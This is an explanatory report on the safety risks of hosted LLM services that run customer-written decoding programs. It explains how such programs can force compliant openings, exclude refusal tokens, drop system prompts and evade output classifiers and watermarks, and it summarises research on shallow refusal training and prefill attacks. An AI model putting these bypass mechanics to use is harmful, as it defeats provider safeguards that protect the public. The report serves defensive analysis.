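# Safety implications of letting customers run custom decoding programs on provider infrastructure

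## How a hosted model picks its words, and what customers can change

A custom decoding program is code that a customer of a language-model service writes and the provider runs on its own servers. It does some or all of the work of turning the model's scores into text, while the model itself stays with the provider. In the more familiar arrangement, the customer sends a prompt and can adjust a few settings, and the provider's software produces the answer. A custom program gives the customer much more control over how the answer is produced, which makes some uses of language models faster and others possible. It also gives the customer control over a step that several of the provider's safety measures rely on.

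### From a prompt to the next token

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but other languages are split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. Every token the model can read or write comes from a large, fixed vocabulary. GPT-4's has more than 100,000 entries, according to *Serve Programs, Not Prompts* (Gim and Zhong, 2025).

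The model is a neural network, a long calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set by training. It takes in the tokens so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and a piece of software called the sampler picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw. The token goes onto the end of the text and the cycle repeats until the sampler picks a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit. Decoding is the process of getting from scores to chosen tokens.

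Once a token has joined the text, the model's next calculation treats it like any other token, and nothing in the input marks where it came from. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely way to begin the answer, and once it is in place, "Darwin" becomes likely. If somebody had inserted "Alfred" instead, the model would have computed its next scores from "Alfred", and "Russel" would presumably have scored high, as in Alfred Russel Wallace.

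The serving engine (the software that runs the model on the provider's hardware) stores intermediate results in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to repeat the full calculation over the whole text for every new token. A token's internal representation depends only on the tokens before it, so, as Gim and Zhong explain, the engine can reuse the stored results as long as the earlier text stays the same. In the usual routine, described in *Pie* (Gim, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the engine processes the entire prompt in parallel to fill the cache, then produces the answer one token at a time, adding to the cache as it goes. To keep the hardware busy, it groups requests into a batch and advances them together. Those requests can belong to different customers, or tenants, and some engines also let requests that open with the same tokens share cache entries.

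### The arithmetic of a choice

Write $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$, $T$ for the temperature, and $b_i$ for a bias, a number that the customer adds to that token's logit. The probability of token $i$ is then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{(z_i + b_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j + b_j)/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With every bias at zero and the temperature at one, this is plain softmax.

Suppose the text so far is "For breakfast I had" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "toast" with a logit of 2, "eggs" with 1 and "soup" with 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "toast" gets a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. The other rows below come from the same calculation after one change.

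| Setting | toast | eggs | soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Bias of +2 on "soup" | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| "eggs" forbidden | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |

(Some rows miss a total of one by a hundredth because of rounding.)

Temperature widens or narrows the gaps between tokens' scores without changing their order. A temperature close to zero amounts to always picking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A very high temperature makes all tokens about equally likely. In a four-token example, Jurafsky and Martin get probabilities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23 at a temperature of 10. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, and drops the rest. "Toast" and "eggs" together reach 0.91, which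 passes the threshold, so "soup" is dropped.

Unlike temperature, a bias can move one token relative to the others. Adding 2 to the logit of "soup" multiplies its odds against each other token by $e^2$, about 7.4, which makes it as likely as "toast". Forbidding a token is equivalent to giving it a bias of minus infinity. The remaining tokens divide its share in proportion to their probabilities, so "toast" is still 7.4 times as likely as "soup" when "eggs" is forbidden. Forbidding both "toast" and "eggs" makes "soup" certain, even if its original probability was one in a million.

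The order of these operations matters. In vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, the sampler applies token bans first, then biases, repetition penalties, temperature, and top-p. Because the bias is added before dividing by temperature, a bias of +2 at a temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to +4 and multiplies the odds by about 55. Bans set logits to minus infinity, so no finite bias can bring a banned token back. Code that returns a whole new set of logits could, so a provider that wants its ban to hold needs to apply it after customer code has run.

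Some services also return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities. For the breakfast tokens these are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them are exactly the gaps between the original logits, because at a temperature of one

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and the last term is the same for every token. So somebody who reads the logprobs knows the logits of those tokens up to a single unknown constant, which is a far closer view of the model's calculation than the text alone offers. Which logits, exactly, depends on the engine. By default vLLM computes logprobs from the model's original scores, before any bias or temperature, and an operator can switch it to report the altered ones.

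### Rising degrees of customer control

Temperature and top-p are the mildest controls. They set how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. A customer can't use them to favour a particular word, and neither changes which token is most likely.

Logit bias lets the customer make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's APIs, permits values from −100 to 100 and says that those near the ends should result in a ban or exclusive selection. The arithmetic supports this, since at a temperature of one a bias of 100 multiplies a token's odds by roughly $3 \times 10^{43}$. The same bias applies at the first token of the answer and at the five-hundredth, so a customer who forces a word this way gets that word over and over. Repetition penalties do respond to the text, but only by a fixed rule that lowers the scores of tokens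 that have already appeared.

Prefill lets the customer write the opening of the answer, and the model continues from there. The customer can therefore choose particular tokens and their order, which a fixed bias can't do. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the stage in which the engine reads the prompt into the KV cache, but here it always means the customer's setting.) Jurafsky and Martin give a harmless example, a prompt that asks whether a review is positive or negative and lists the choices as (P) and (N). The prompt ends partway into the assistant's reply, with the words "I believe the best answer is:" and an open bracket, so hardly any token except P or N is likely to come next. Prefill works because, as described earlier, the model's calculation treats an opening the same way whether the sampler drew it or a customer typed it. Prefill gives the customer no further control once the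 opening ends.

In constrained decoding, the customer supplies a format, such as a template for structured data or a formal grammar, and at every step until the text ends the engine forbids all tokens that would break it. If the format calls for a date in digits, then after the four digits of the year the engine might allow only a hyphen. Gim and Zhong describe the mechanism as a state machine inside the generation loop, which tracks which point of the format the text has reached and looks up what may come next. Each step works like the "eggs forbidden" row of the table, with a different list of forbidden tokens. Forbidden tokens stay forbidden even when all the allowed ones are improbable, so engines can guarantee that the output will fit the format. SGLang, another open-source serving engine, offers this guarantee for JSON templates (JSON is a common format for structured data), text patterns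 and grammars.

A grammar can only permit or forbid words. It can't make one somewhat more likely, as a logit bias can, so each option on the scale doesn't always include everything the lower ones can do. A logits processor comes closer to including it all. It is a function that receives the logits at each step, changes them in any way its author likes, and passes them to the sampler. vLLM's design guide for developers, *Logits Processors*, explains that the function can also track the tokens generated so far, so its rule can depend on the text. For example, it might discourage long words after the second paragraph, or allow only the end token once the answer reaches a certain length. There is no built-in limit on how far it can depart from the model's scores. The instructions for both SGLang and vLLM use the same toy example, a processor that rules out every token but one.

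Who writes the processor matters at least as much as what it can do. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, the operator loads processors when the engine starts, and nobody can add one for an individual request. Customers can only pass values to a processor the operator has chosen, which is closer to adjusting a setting than to running their own code. In SGLang, customers can include their own processor in a request if the operator has enabled this.

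With a logits processor, the engine still runs the loop. At each step it computes one set of logits, selects one token and permanently adds it to the text. A full decoding program takes over the loop itself, which gives it abilities that a logits processor lacks. In the design of Gim and colleagues, the program requests a pass through the model, reads the probabilities of the leading candidates and determines what to do with them. It can try several continuations side by side and keep one. It can copy, keep or discard parts of the KV cache, and mask earlier tokens so that the model's next calculation leaves them out. It can also call an outside web service mid-sentence and insert the reply into the text. The program controls what the customer receives, which need not be the text that the loop produced.

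Running a custom decoding program on the provider's machines takes much less data transfer and time than sending the probabilities to the customer's computer. Gim and Zhong calculate that a full set of probabilities for GPT-4's vocabulary takes up about 200 kilobytes, so a 1,000-token answer would mean sending some 200 megabytes. The model would also have to pause at every token while the customer's computer made its choice. Gim and colleagues put a round trip between client and server at tens of milliseconds, compared with a few milliseconds for a small model to generate a token.

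### What the provider wants to protect

Some of the safeguards at stake concern the generated text. Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests, but only by changing the logits so that tokens that begin a refusal become likely. The decoding step then determines whether a refusal appears. An output classifier is a separate model that reads the generated text and can stop or flag it. It runs after a token has been picked, and it is useful only if it reads the text the customer will actually get. Monitoring for misuse across many requests depends on records that tie activity to an account or a person. OpenAI, for example, has a request field for a stable identifier for each end user, to help detect people who break its usage policies, and a moderation setting that can score or block both prompts and answers. Text watermarks are statistical patterns that let a detector recognise machine-written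 text later. The kind relevant here is added through the choice of tokens, which is the step a decoding program replaces.

The provider also has to protect its model, its machines and its other customers. The model's parameters are expensive to produce, and most commercial providers keep them secret. A customer might try to work out some of them from the model's answers (model extraction) or train a rival model on its outputs (distillation), and detailed probabilities carry more information for either purpose than plain text does. The host machine also now runs the customer's code on the same hardware that holds other customers' prompts and cached results.

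Gim and Zhong, who argue in favour of customer programs, acknowledge that running them "fundamentally shifts the trust boundary", because customers now send code instead of data. They name resource exhaustion, model confidentiality, jailbreaking (getting a model to produce what its training tells it to refuse) and the extraction of parameters from probabilities as concerns, but they ran no experiments to test how serious each one is. They propose sandboxes, which limit what a piece of code can reach, along with accounting for the resources each program uses and fine-grained access control. These are mostly ordinary computer security tools. A sandbox can keep a program away from another tenant's files, but it doesn't stop the program from choosing every token of the answer.

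## Serving systems that run customers' programs

Many applications need to do something between one token and the next, such as look up a fact or check a rule, and doing this from outside the server adds delay. Gim and Zhong use the example of a code editor that suggests how to finish a line. Every keystroke changes the prompt. If a good suggestion depends on the documentation of a software library, the model generates a request for it, the server passes the request to the editor, and the editor fetches the documentation and sends everything back as a new prompt. The editor's developers know which parts of the text will recur, but they can't tell the server which cached results to keep. They may also want suggestions that follow their company's coding conventions, which they can't get by adjusting the temperature or turning on a JSON setting.

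A detour through the client can add computation as well as network delay. Serving engines mostly treat each request as unrelated to the last. Gim and colleagues point out that the engine may therefore have discarded its KV cache by the time the documentation arrives, and then it has to process the whole history again. Engines try to reuse text they have already processed, but they follow general rules that aren't tailored to the application. A developer can also modify the engine, but the changes take a lot of work to make and maintain. vLLM's developers considered dropping beam search, a method that follows several candidate texts at once, because of the complexity it added.

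A provider could instead send the probabilities to the customer and let the customer choose each token. This would usually take less bandwidth than Gim and Zhong's figure of 200 kilobytes per token, because few decoding methods need all 100,000 probabilities. The 256 most likely tokens would fit into about 1.5 kilobytes, at two bytes for each probability and four for each token's number. Delay is a harder problem than bandwidth. A round trip of 30 milliseconds at every token would add nearly half to the 64 milliseconds per token that Gim and colleagues measured for vLLM with a model of 8 billion parameters, and it would nearly triple the time for a model of 1 billion.

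### Steering the engine's loop

In 2024 Microsoft Research released a prototype in which the engine runs the generation loop and the customer's program steers it. The announcement, *AI Controller Interface*, describes it as a "prompt-as-program" interface for code that users, tenants or the platform itself might write. The programs, called controllers, are modules in WebAssembly (Wasm), a portable program format that runs inside a sandbox. They run on the CPU of the machine that hosts the model, while the GPU computes the logits.

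The engine calls the controller before, during and after each token. In the first call, the controller can stop the generation, pause it or split it into parallel branches. In the second, it chooses which tokens to allow, and it can also rewind to an earlier point or insert a run of fixed tokens. In the third, it receives the token that the engine picked and updates its records. Because the second call runs at the same time as the model's own calculation, the controller has to choose the allowed tokens before the new logits exist, and it sees almost nothing of the model's probabilities.

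*Artificial Intelligence Controller Interface (AICI)*, the guide that accompanies Microsoft Research's code, includes an example in which a script makes the model answer in a numbered list. The prompt is a request for the most popular types of vehicles and doesn't mention a list. The script writes "1.", lets the model generate the rest of the line, and repeats this for each number up to five. The model fills in cars, motorcycles, bicycles, trucks and boats. The usage record shows 16 sampled tokens and 37 ready-made ones, but a reader of the finished list couldn't tell which were which.

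Most of a controller's work fits into time that the processor would otherwise spend waiting. A generation step takes 20 to 50 milliseconds on the Nvidia A100 that Microsoft Research used. Working out the allowed tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 took about 2 milliseconds for the full grammar of the C programming language and 0.3 for a simple text pattern. Some overhead still delays the next token, by about 0.3 milliseconds per step with ten texts in progress and 0.7 with forty. Controllers can't open files, reach the network or read a clock. According to the guide, the interface would "eventually" support clouds shared by several tenants.

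The same guide now directs readers who only want constrained decoding to llguidance, a library that grew out of the project. With llguidance, the customer sends a grammar and no code. At each step, the library must find every token the grammar permits in a vocabulary that may have 128,000 entries. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same opening characters share a branch, so when the grammar rules out a character, the library can skip all the tokens below it in the tree. The LLGuidance developers report that this and several other shortcuts reduce the average time to about 50 microseconds per token on a demanding set of JSON templates.

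This narrow version is the one that spread. vLLM, SGLang and Google's Chromium browser project all use llguidance, and OpenAI had adopted it by May 2025 for Structured Outputs, which makes answers follow a customer's JSON template. A provider has good reason to prefer grammars, because they can't contact another server or copy probabilities, and the provider's own code does all the processing. But a grammar still determines which answers are possible. One llguidance example allows the model either to fill in a postal address or to write a sentence that begins "Sorry, I can't help you". Whoever writes the grammar decides whether to include the second option, and without it the model can't decline in words.

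### Moving the loop into the program

Symphony, which Gim and Zhong proposed in 2025, moves the generation loop entirely out of the engine and into the customer's program. The system is modeled on an operating system, and the program runs much like an ordinary process. It calls the model through a single function, *pred*, passing it some tokens, their positions in the text and a KV cache. The function adds the tokens to the cache and returns a full set of next-token probabilities for each of them. The program controls everything that happens between calls.

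Since *pred* accepts several tokens at once, a program can use speculative decoding. It guesses a few tokens ahead by a method that takes little compute, runs them all through the model in one pass, and keeps the ones that the model's probabilities support. An engine can offer this too, but usually as a setting for the whole server. In Symphony, each customer can choose a method for each task or write a new one.

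Symphony stores KV caches as files, which can outlast the programs that made them. A program can copy these files, merge them, cut pieces out of them or share them with other programs. The files have access permissions. Gim and Zhong give the example of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which every program might be allowed to read but only the administrator could change. This protects the instructions from tampering, but programs don't have to use them. A program can start with an empty file, and then the model never processes the system prompt unless the provider adds a rule that forces it in.

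The evidence for Symphony's speed is preliminary. Gim and Zhong simulated an application that answers questions from 100 documents, each 3,000 tokens long. Their program kept cached results for only the 20 most popular topics. It reached up to seven times the throughput of existing systems such as vLLM when a few topics attracted most of the questions. All the programs in the test were identical, and they started and finished together, so the results leave out the overhead of scheduling a mixture of different programs. The results are decent evidence that an application's developers can manage a cache better than a general rule can, but little evidence of how a server would perform when running many unrelated customers' programs.

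### How Pie divides the work

Gim and Zhong then built Pie with two colleagues at Yale and presented it in October 2025. Pie is a working system of about 13,650 lines of code that supports Meta's Llama models. Customers can write its programs, called inferlets, in any language that compiles to Wasm, including Rust, C++ and Python.

Pie splits the model's calculation, which Symphony handles in one function, into three stages. *Embed* turns tokens or images into embeddings, the lists of numbers the model operates on. *Forward* runs the main calculation, reading from the KV cache and adding to it. *Sample* turns the result into probabilities for the next token. Despite its name, this stage leaves the choice of token to the customer's program.

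By default the program receives only the 256 most likely tokens. Gim and colleagues set this limit to save memory, since the full list for Llama 3 has 128,000 entries. Customers can change the limit, so a provider that wanted to keep the rest of the distribution private would have to make it a cap that customers can't raise.

Pie has 42 functions, 18 of which deal with the model and its memory. The other 24 need no GPU and cover tasks such as exchanging messages with the customer or other programs and fetching web pages. Network access is a large difference between Pie and Microsoft's controllers. It lets an agent (an application in which the model works through a task by calling outside tools) call tools without returning to the client each time. It also gives text a second way out of the server, because a program can post it to a website without sending it to the customer who launched the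 program.

Pie also gives programs direct control of the KV cache, which it divides into pages of 8 to 32 tokens. A program manages its own pages and can export them under a name so that another program can import them. This sharing is efficient, but it could reveal information to other customers.

Pie itself has three layers:

- The application layer launches the customers' programs, runs each one in its own sandbox and shuts it down.
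- The control layer receives the programs' function calls. It deals with web requests and messages itself, allocates cache pages, and collects the calls that need the GPU into batches.
- The inference layer runs those batches on the GPU and returns the results.

Batching is essential if customers' programs are to share a GPU at a reasonable price. Whenever the GPU is idle, Pie's control layer sends it a batch of compatible calls, which may come from many different programs. With 128 programs running, Pie completed about 85 requests a second with this policy and fewer than 6 without batching. Memory is harder to share. When programs request more cache than the GPU can hold, Pie shuts down the most recently started ones until there is enough, so an early program that uses a lot of cache can cause a later one to be shut down.

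The control layer is also a good place for a provider to monitor programs, because every token a program feeds back to the model and every message it sends passes through that layer. Gim and colleagues describe no safety check there. Their paper includes watermarking and output validation, but only as sample programs, of 43 and 52 lines, that customers may choose to run. In a commercial service, someone would have to make these checks mandatory.

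### Ten tokens, step by step

The simplest complete program in the Pie paper continues the text "Hello, " by ten tokens. With an ordinary API, a customer would send the text and set a length limit of ten. In Pie, the program first converts the text into token numbers, then reserves memory for the prompt's embeddings, one slot for the newest token, and enough cache for the prompt plus ten more tokens. It embeds the prompt and calls *forward* once, which fills the cache with the prompt's intermediate results and writes the model's output for the prompt's last token to the slot.

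The program then runs a loop ten times. In each round, it requests the next-token probabilities computed from the slot's contents, takes the most likely token, converts it to text and prints it. It then embeds that token at the next position and calls *forward* again. The call uses the existing cache, adds an entry for the new token and puts a new output in the slot. After the loop, the program releases the memory and ends.

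The customer writes the line of this program that picks each token. Replacing "take the most likely" with a weighted random draw gives ordinary sampling. Replacing it with "take the next word of this poem" makes the program print the poem, while the model still computes what might follow each word. A separate line does the printing, so the program can feed tokens back to the model without sending them to the customer. The customer also decides when the program stops. This loop never checks for the end token, so it would run for all ten rounds even if the model gave that token a probability of 99% after the third.

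Few customers would want to write all of this by hand. Pie comes with a support library that reduces the example to three lines and supplies common sampling methods and stopping rules. Gim and colleagues expect many applications to use only such libraries or other people's finished programs. The library makes honest use easier, but it doesn't limit what a determined customer can do, because the lower-level functions remain available.

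### What programmability costs and gains

Gim and colleagues tested Pie on one Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. They ran Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the client connected from a campus network.

Pie launches a program in roughly the time it takes to generate a token or two. With up to 896 programs requesting a launch at once, the average wait was 10 to 50 milliseconds if Pie already had a compiled copy, and 35 to 81 milliseconds if the client had to upload the program and Pie had to compile it. For plain text completion, Pie's runtime overhead compares with vLLM's as follows.

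| Model size | vLLM, time per token | Pie, time per token | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 64.06 ms | 65.59 ms | 1.53 ms (2.4%) |
| 3 billion | 30.30 ms | 32.01 ms | 1.71 ms (5.6%) |
| 1 billion | 16.83 ms | 18.75 ms | 1.92 ms (11.4%) |

Hardly any of the extra time comes from the sandbox. Gim and colleagues put the Wasm overhead at about a thousandth of a millisecond per token. In the 8-billion-parameter test, 1.32 of the 1.53 milliseconds arose because Pie has to send the probabilities to a program elsewhere and wait for its choice, whereas an ordinary engine can pick the token on the GPU without interrupting its work. The overhead is a small percentage of the total time for the larger models tested because their calculations take so long. It would presumably be an even smaller percentage for the much larger models that commercial providers run. But those models need many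 GPUs working together, and Pie's control layer so far serves only one inference backend.

Pie's gains depend heavily on the task. In one test, where an agent using the 1-billion-parameter model made eight web requests, Pie finished up to 15% sooner than the other engines and handled up to 30% more agents in the same time. The advantage grew with the number of outside calls, and there was none with fewer than two. Most of the benefit with small models came from avoiding round trips to the client, but keeping the cache during each outside call mattered more with the 8-billion-parameter model.

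An agent achieved a larger gain, with 3.5 times the throughput of a Python version running on vLLM. It used some tools far more than others, so the program kept the popular tools' instructions in the cache. It mostly didn't need to wait for a tool's reply, so the program called each tool as soon as the model had finished writing the call. It called most tools only once, so the program dropped those tools' instructions after use. Gim and colleagues chose an application to fit these optimisations, so the figure is better read as an example of what a good fit can bring than as a typical result. Pie only matched SGLang for output in a fixed JSON format, and a customer who needs nothing else has little reason to write a decoding program. The comparisons used vLLM 0.6.0 and SGLang 0.4.4, and both engines have changed since.

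### Logits processors in SGLang and vLLM

Most providers of open models run engines such as SGLang and vLLM rather than systems like Pie. The nearest equivalent in these engines is a logits processor, and the two engines differ in who may supply one.

SGLang can let customers send a processor with a request. The customer's software packs Python code into a string, the server unpacks it, and the engine runs it at every step. The operator has to turn this feature on for the whole server, so an operator who wants to offer it to only some customers has to sort their requests before they reach the engine. Unlike Pie and Microsoft's prototype, SGLang does not run the code in a Wasm sandbox. The unpacking step is itself a danger, because it can allow an outsider to take over the host under some configurations, as the CERT Coordination Center's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path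 traversal vulnerability* (2026) reports.

According to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, a guide to using SGLang with the company's Dynamo serving software, SGLang passes a logits processor a batch of logits and the parameters sent with each request, but not the position each text has reached. A processor that must act differently at different points therefore has to keep its own count, as NVIDIA's test processor does. The test processor makes the model answer "Hello world!" to an ordinary chat request by forcing one token after another, which shows that a processor can determine the output regardless of the model's own scores.

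In vLLM, where only the operator can load a processor, the engine creates a single instance at start-up and calls it for every batch, according to the vLLM edition of NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*. vLLM gives this instance the logits for the whole batch and read-only access to the tokens of the requests in it. This is reasonable for code that the operator wrote or chose, but a tenant's code in the same position could read other tenants' prompts, so the feature couldn't be opened to customers without changes.

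Limiting customers to supplying arguments doesn't guarantee that those arguments are harmless. vLLM's toy processor rules out every token except the one specified by the customer's argument. If an operator installed a version that accepted a list of tokens to force in order, customers would have much the same power as SGLang's option gives them. The difference is that the operator can see in advance everything the processor can do. vLLM also lets the processor's author write a check that rejects unacceptable arguments before the request reaches the sampler.

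NVIDIA has supported custom logits processors in two ways in NIM, the packaged software it sells for running models. An experimental feature, off by default, loaded Python processors while the server was running. NVIDIA warned that this could slow the server, produce incorrect output or crash the application. NVIDIA's *Custom Logits Processing* describes the other way, in which NIM passes the operator's processor to vLLM and vLLM's rules apply.

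### What the designers say about security

The people who built these systems acknowledge the risks but have done little work on them so far. Gim and Zhong suggest sandboxing programs with Wasm, filters on the requests a program can make to the operating system, or lightweight virtual machines. Gim and colleagues discuss security in one paragraph of the Pie paper, where they list much the same risks as the Symphony paper and add leaks through side channels (indirect signals such as timing). They write that a comprehensive treatment is beyond the paper's scope and that hardening is essential before anyone adopts Pie commercially.

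They also suggest that providers start by granting each program only the particular network access it needs, setting quotas and rate limits for each program, and restricting or blurring the probabilities, for instance by capping how many tokens a program can look up. These are sensible measures against most of the problems on their list, but not against jailbreaks. The paper treats jailbreaks as a misuse of what a program can read, but a program in Pie can also force tokens. It can pass any token in the vocabulary to *embed* and have the model continue from there, whether it can look up one token or 256, so a cap on lookups would not stop it. Controllers in Microsoft's prototype could already force tokens without reading any probabilities.

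The same access to the decoding step could help a provider. Gim and colleagues say that current engines make safety filters and watermarks awkward to add, because both need code that runs around the time each token is chosen. A provider could write such code itself, run it on every request, as vLLM's design already allows, and then decide how much the customer's code may do. Neither Symphony nor Pie has a mechanism for combining the two so that the provider's code overrides the customer's.

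### Use since 2025

Pie remains a research release. In the package notes for version 0.2.0, published in October 2025, Gim and colleagues recommend it for testing and research only. No direct successor had appeared publicly by December 2026, and no commercial host seems to offer full decoding programs, through Pie or a similar system. Customers of the large providers can send something closer to llguidance's grammars.

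In *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe*, Kamahori, Li and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents write complete serving systems, each for one particular model, chip and workload. The systems matched vLLM and SGLang on a common set-up and ran 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on unusual ones. This approach gives an organisation with its own hardware much of the speed that a custom program promises, without requiring a provider to run a stranger's code next to other customers' data. It doesn't help a customer who wants to use a model that only the provider has.

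The closest thing to a running service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an academic project that keeps large models loaded on shared machines and runs experiments that researchers write on their own computers. The service exists for studying models' internals, as *NNsight and NDIF* explains, so it exposes more than Pie does. Users can read and alter the intermediate results of the model's calculation, and NDIF's project page lists access to the parameters themselves among its features. NDIF can allow this because its models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can already download their parameters. A commercial provider that gave the same access to a private model would risk revealing parameters it wants to keep secret.

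## Refusal training when the customer chooses the tokens

Refusal training makes refusals likely in two main ways, both of which leave the sampler unchanged. Developers train the model on examples of good refusals to make those tokens more probable. They also have the model generate its own answers and reward the better ones.

Suppose a model can start its answer only with "Sure" or "Sorry". Before refusal training, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1 on a harmful request. After training, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.98. The odds of "Sorry" have risen from 1:9 to 49:1, a factor of 441, so training moved the gap between the two logits by about 6.1. With the provider's sampler at a temperature of one, roughly one answer in fifty would still start with "Sure".

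When a customer's program picks the tokens, the model's probability of starting with "Sorry" no longer predicts how often it will refuse. The program can choose a compliant opening instead, even if the model rates it as unlikely. Stronger training of the same kind doesn't fix this, because the program can exclude "Sorry" however likely it is. A developer's reported refusal rate therefore describes the model only under a particular sampling method.

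Those figures vary widely even when nobody interferes. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. On 61 harmful coding requests, each repeated ten times without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused 84.3% of the time. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time.

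Public studies have found that control over decoding can raise the rate at which models comply with harmful requests. How much a customer gains depends on what the model writes after the customer intervenes. A customer who dictates every word gets back only their own text. The danger arises when the customer picks a few tokens and the model supplies knowledge the customer doesn't have. Training can affect what the model supplies, so safety depends heavily on how the model continues an answer after a harmful opening.

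### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied this in two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters. It compared the chat version of each model, which had gone through refusal training, with the base version, which had only learned to predict text. The benchmark had 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful.

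The refusals were formulaic. Llama 2's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then placed a refusal, "I apologize, but I cannot", at the start of the base models' answers. This reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models have already learned that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. Training that only made a few opening words more likely would therefore look almost as good in ordinary tests as training that changed the whole answer.

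To see whether the chat models relied on this shortcut, the researchers took a harmful answer to each request and compared the chat and base models' probabilities at every position in it. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_k = \sum_v P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

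Here $x$ is the request, $h_{<k}$ stands for the tokens of the harmful answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the two models give identical probabilities, $D_k$ is zero. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example it is about 2.16. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model without refusal training. Consistent with this, the rate of harmful answers climbed from near zero to more than 50% as the harmful opening grew longer.

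A little algebra shows how training can end up there. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Refusal training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first probability. The second can stay close to one, in which case the model will write the rest of the answer once something else supplies the first token.

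Ordinary training data did little to teach the models to refuse partway through a harmful answer. Human writers hardly ever start giving harmful instructions and then refuse mid-sentence. When a model trains on its own answers to harmful requests, it soon opens nearly all of them with a refusal, so it almost never starts a harmful answer and is rarely penalized for how it would continue one.

These numbers come from two small models trained by the methods of 2023 and early 2024, so they don't measure how deep refusal training goes in a model released in 2026. The explanation still applies to any developer who trains only on answers that begin well.

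### Training a model to recover

The remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed follows directly from the diagnosis. They made training examples that consist of a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. With $r$ for the refusal and $k$ for the number of harmful tokens before it, the training minimises

$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha) \, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y' \mid x')\big]$$

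The first term makes the refusal more probable after a bad start. The second uses harmless instructions $x'$ with the original model's answers $y'$ to change the model's normal behaviour as little as possible. Half of the time $k$ was zero, which gives a conventional refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2, and 256 harmful examples were enough.

The researchers couldn't repeat Meta's training, so they applied this as an extra round of training to the finished Llama 2 chat model. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after that round. The second and third rows each cover two sets of requests.

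| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening already in place | 42–57% | 3–5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 55% and 84% | 11% and 1% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 37% and 66% | 18% and 19% |

The KL divergence also rose at later positions, as intended. On a general test of usefulness, the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That is a small loss for such a large improvement, although the openings in the test had at most 40 tokens, well within the range covered in training.

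A second remedy applies to fine-tuning, in which a customer continues a model's training on other data. Qi and colleagues kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to those of the original model and let the probabilities of later tokens change more. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers in 88.9% of cases without this constraint and in 4.6% with it. The constraint also preserved most of the gains from legitimate fine-tuning. On a summarising task, for instance, the score was 50.1 with the constraint and 51.7 without. Protecting five tokens preserved most of the refusals, which is good evidence for the diagnosis. But a decoding program does not change the model's parameters, so limiting how they may change offers no protection against it.

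Recovery training is partly relevant to decoding programs. The tests with a harmful opening all imitate a customer who interferes once, at the beginning, and then lets the sampler run. Under those conditions, a model that has learned to turn back will usually do so. But a decoding program can keep choosing tokens after the opening, so even when the model's probabilities shift towards a refusal, the program can choose a different continuation.

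In that case, the output depends on the tokens other than the refusal. Excluding some tokens doesn't change the odds among the rest, as the breakfast table showed. So if training only raised the probability of refusing, the harmful continuation is as likely relative to the other remaining options as it was before training. If training also made harmful detail unlikely compared with vague or harmless text, the customer gets much less of it. A developer who expected customers to control decoding would want the second effect, but couldn't distinguish it from the first by only counting refusals.

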